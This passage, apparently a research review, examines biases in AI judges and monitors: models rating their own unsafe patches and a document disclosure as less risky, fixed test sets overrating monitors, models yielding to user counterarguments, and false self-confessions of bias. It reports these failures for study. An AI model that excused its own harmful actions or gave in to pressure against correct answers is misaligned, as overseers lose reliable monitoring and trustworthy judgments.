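The bias also led models to overlook risks. In one setting, it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted comment. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its disclosure of documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Extreme shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about risky code didn't consistently reduce the bias.

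The computer-use results may overstate the leniency somewhat, because the researchers excluded cases where a model either substituted a safer action or refused to accept that it had taken the harmful one. In those cases, the model would probably have rated the harmful action as very risky.

### Placement matters more than stated authorship

The researchers also tested whether telling the judge who wrote a patch changed its ratings. They kept insecure patches in the fresh user turn and told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings across these conditions typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Moving the model's own patch into an assistant turn lowered its risk ratings by much more, even with no statement of authorship.

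This result and the story-ingredient experiment are both compatible with a small effect of written labels, though they seem to conflict. The label "your own selection" raised every judge's scores in the story-ingredient experiment, but the average difference between labels was only 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

The previous-turn test comes close to isolating the chat role, because the action and the rating scale stay the same. However, the baseline asks about a "proposed" patch or a hypothetical action, while the assistant turn presents something already done. The conversation before the action can also differ. In the same-turn version of the code-risk test, the model has just read the planted comment that led it to write the unsafe patch, and that comment might also make the patch look acceptable. Putting the action in an earlier user message and asking for the rating in a later one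 would help separate the effect of the role from these differences.

For code, the bias was strongest when the judge had written the patch itself, and another model's patch in the assistant turn often got little or no increase in its rating. This is evidence against the idea that judges are simply more lenient when asked in a follow-up question, since that should raise the ratings of every author's patch. A shared blind spot doesn't explain the result either, because the same model rated the same patch lower in a fresh context.

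Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognize their own answers. But recognition can't be the whole cause, because ratings also shifted in the computer-use setting, where the judges hadn't produced any of the actions.

The results are less clear for essays that the judges hadn't written. The researchers write that models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it was attributed to them. But if the caption on their ranking of the ten models is right, seven were harsher on essays attributed to them. The caption may have the sign reversed, which would remove the contradiction.

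### Why fixed examples overrate a monitor

A monitor is an AI judge that checks an agent's actions for errors or danger. Developers often test monitors on a fixed set of actions taken by other models or people. If the monitor will later judge its own actions, this test can miss the bias, which is often weak or absent when the monitor judges someone else's work.

Suppose a monitor gives the flawed patches in such a collection an average of 3 out of 10 and the sound ones an average of 8. The developer blocks everything below 6. In use, the monitor rates flawed patches that it wrote itself and gives them an average of 6. About half of them get through, although the developer expected from the test that the monitor would catch nearly all of them.

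Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the patches were in the assistant turn, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated them itself. Because these scores come from different judges, the comparison can't show by itself that authorship caused the gap. The better evidence is that GPT-5 also scored 0.99 in a fresh context, and that across many pairings of judge and author, the bias was concentrated in those where both were the same model.

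Developers can avoid most of the problem by copying the log and the action into a new conversation. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the log again, whereas a follow-up question can reuse the earlier computation. It also leaves other cues in place, such as speaker names and the order of events. Developers who use a follow-up question instead should at least test the monitor on actions it has just produced.

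### When the user argues back

A user may also object after a judge has answered. Kim and Khashabi tested how eight models responded to the same counterargument in two formats, using multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers with reasons. In one format, the first model received the second model's full argument as the user's reply to its own answer. In the other, the first model saw the question and both arguments in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one.

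The researchers picked the disagreements so that the first answer was right about half the time. Whenever it was wrong, the counterargument supported the right answer. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the counterargument.

| First answer | Counterargument as user's reply | Both arguments side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45% | 31% |
| Wrong | 66% | 56% |
| All cases | 56% | 44% |

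Seven of the eight models chose the counterargument more often when it came as a reply from the user than when the two arguments were shown side by side. The gap was almost 30 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B but only 5 for DeepSeek-V3, where it wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini chose the counterargument less often as a reply (38%) than side by side (46%). The order of the arguments may have contributed. GPT-4o-mini favored the second of two news summaries in the swap test by Zhang and colleagues, so the counterargument would have had an advantage in the side-by-side format if it always came second.

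Because half of the first answers were right, the extra changes of mind did little net harm. Reconsidering raised accuracy by about 11 points after a user's reply and by 12 points in the side-by-side format. The difference matters more for a model that is usually right. If 90% of the first answers had been right and the models had changed their minds at the same rates, accuracy would have fallen by 34 points after a user's reply and by 22 points side by side.

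This result and the self-attribution result could both be true, even though the model's first answer was in an assistant turn and should have benefited from that. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the user only requests a rating, while in Kim and Khashabi's, the user presents a rival answer. A model could be too lenient toward its own work when nobody objects and too quick to abandon it when somebody does.

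Other results suggest that the user tag alone doesn't explain why the models switched to the user's answer. When the user's message asked the model to assess a bare answer such as "C" and to consider its own earlier analysis, the models switched to that answer 24% of the time. When the user wrote "The answer should be C", they switched 85% of the time. Both messages carried the user tag and gave no reasons, so the difference of about 60 points comes from the wording. The models may have treated the second message as an instruction.

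Comparing a reply with a side-by-side choice therefore tests the whole conversational format, including the wording of the request, and only suggests that the role has an effect. A cleaner test would keep the layout and wording the same and change only whether the counterargument is attributed to the user, a tool or another assistant.

### A confession in the log

An agent's own statements can also mislead a judge. A researcher ran into this problem while using Petri, a tool in which one model questions another and a judge scores the transcript. The researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5 divide $100,000 between two scientists to test whether it favored people who had treated it well.

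Some transcripts got high scores for favoritism, mostly because the model said it had been biased after the questioner hinted that it might have been. To check whether this was true, the researcher compared the model's decisions with and without chat logs that showed one scientist being polite to it and the other being rude. Over 100 runs, the model gave the polite scientist an average of $54,788 with the logs and $55,891 without them, so the comparison showed no sign of favoritism toward the polite scientist.

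The model still tended to admit bias when later asked to reflect on its decision, even in some cases where it had given the rude scientist more money. Its admissions were therefore poor evidence of what had influenced the decision, and a judge that took them as proof was measuring how easily the model accepts blame.

This case suggests that the judge gave too much weight to what the agent said about itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant role. The judge might have given the same confession as much weight from any speaker. Scoring each log twice, once in full and once cut off just after the money was divided, would show how much the confession affected the score. Moving the confession into another speaker's turn would test whether it mattered who made it.

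### Conversations between several people

Logs and chats with several speakers are harder to follow than a single question and answer, because the judge must track who is replying to whom. *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on simulated group chats. Six models wrote casual conversations between three characters on topics such as hobbies or planning an imaginary heist. Eight graduate students and three AI judges compared pairs of these conversations and could declare a tie.

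The judges' overall preferences matched the students' in 46% to 49% of 319 comparisons. Samanta and colleagues summarize the agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each side picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, pₒ was 0.46 and pₑ about 0.39, which gives a kappa of 0.11. The other two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.14 and 0.18.

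The judges almost never declared a tie, while the students did so 21% of the time. When the students picked a winner, the judges agreed with them roughly 60% of the time, somewhat better than chance. The students also agreed only modestly with one another (kappa of 0.29), so probably much of the disagreement is a matter of taste. The judges agreed with one another far more (0.68), which suggests that they shared preferences that the students didn't have.

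Samanta and colleagues blame style and length. The judges gave GPT-5.1's conversations a win rate of 86% to 100%, while the students gave them 44%. The judges also generally preferred models that wrote longer turns. The researchers then replaced one of three Llama characters with GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 preferred the mixed conversation to the original on all ten topics, and preferred an all-GPT conversation to the mixed one every time. The students had no clear preference in either comparison.

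In another test, the researchers shuffled the turns of GPT-5.1's conversations, so that replies no longer followed the remarks they answered. The same two judges still preferred the shuffled versions to coherent conversations by Qwen 3 30B on all ten topics. *Style over Substance*, a shorter account of this research by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, calls the judges "style classifiers" but adds that they can detect extreme topic drift.

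The shuffling test is weaker than it looks, because Qwen was the least popular of the six models with the students and two of the three judges. A judge might detect that the GPT-5.1 conversation was out of order and still rate it as less bad than the Qwen conversation. Comparing each conversation with a shuffled copy of itself would show whether turn order affects the judges' choices.

None of these tests changed a speaker's name or role while keeping the words the same, so they provide no direct evidence that names or roles affect judges. They do suggest that a judge can be drawn to one speaker's style and pay too little attention to how the turns relate to each other. A judge reading a debate or an agent's log could therefore overlook whether a speaker answered an objection.

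### Which speakers survive a summary

When a judge reads a summary, a speaker's place in the original record can affect whether the judge sees their argument. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. For each speaker, another model extracted everything the summary attributed to them. The researchers compared the extract with the original speech using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A low score means the summary omitted or misrepresented the speaker.

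The researchers tested an ordinary summary of the whole debate and a two-level method, in which a model summarizes each speech separately, combines the issues, positions, arguments and proposals by type, and merges the results. The table gives scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the researchers' regression coefficients.

| Model | Ordinary summary: start, middle, end | Two-level summary: start, middle, end |
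|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The Claude models represented early speakers best, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last ones and often ignored speakers in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had the weakest order effect. The two-level method made the scores more even for all five models, but partly by lowering the opening speakers' scores. With Claude Sonnet 4, the opening speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

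Asking the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. But it made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, lowering the estimated score for a speaker in the middle from 0.42 to 0.28.

These results only suggest that a speech's position matters, because Cunningham and colleagues didn't change the order of the speeches. Opening speakers in a parliament often present the proposal under debate, and later speakers may repeat points that a good summary needs only once. But content alone can't easily explain why the Claude models favored the start of the debates while the small models favored the end of the same debates. Many of the speeches would still make sense in a different order, so the researchers could shuffle them and see whether each speaker's score changed.

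A summary of an agent's log could have the same problem if it covers the first and last steps well but leaves out a risky action in the middle. Summarizing each step separately might help, but the final summary would have to preserve the order of events, because forwarding a contract after reading a warning is worse than forwarding it before seeing the warning.
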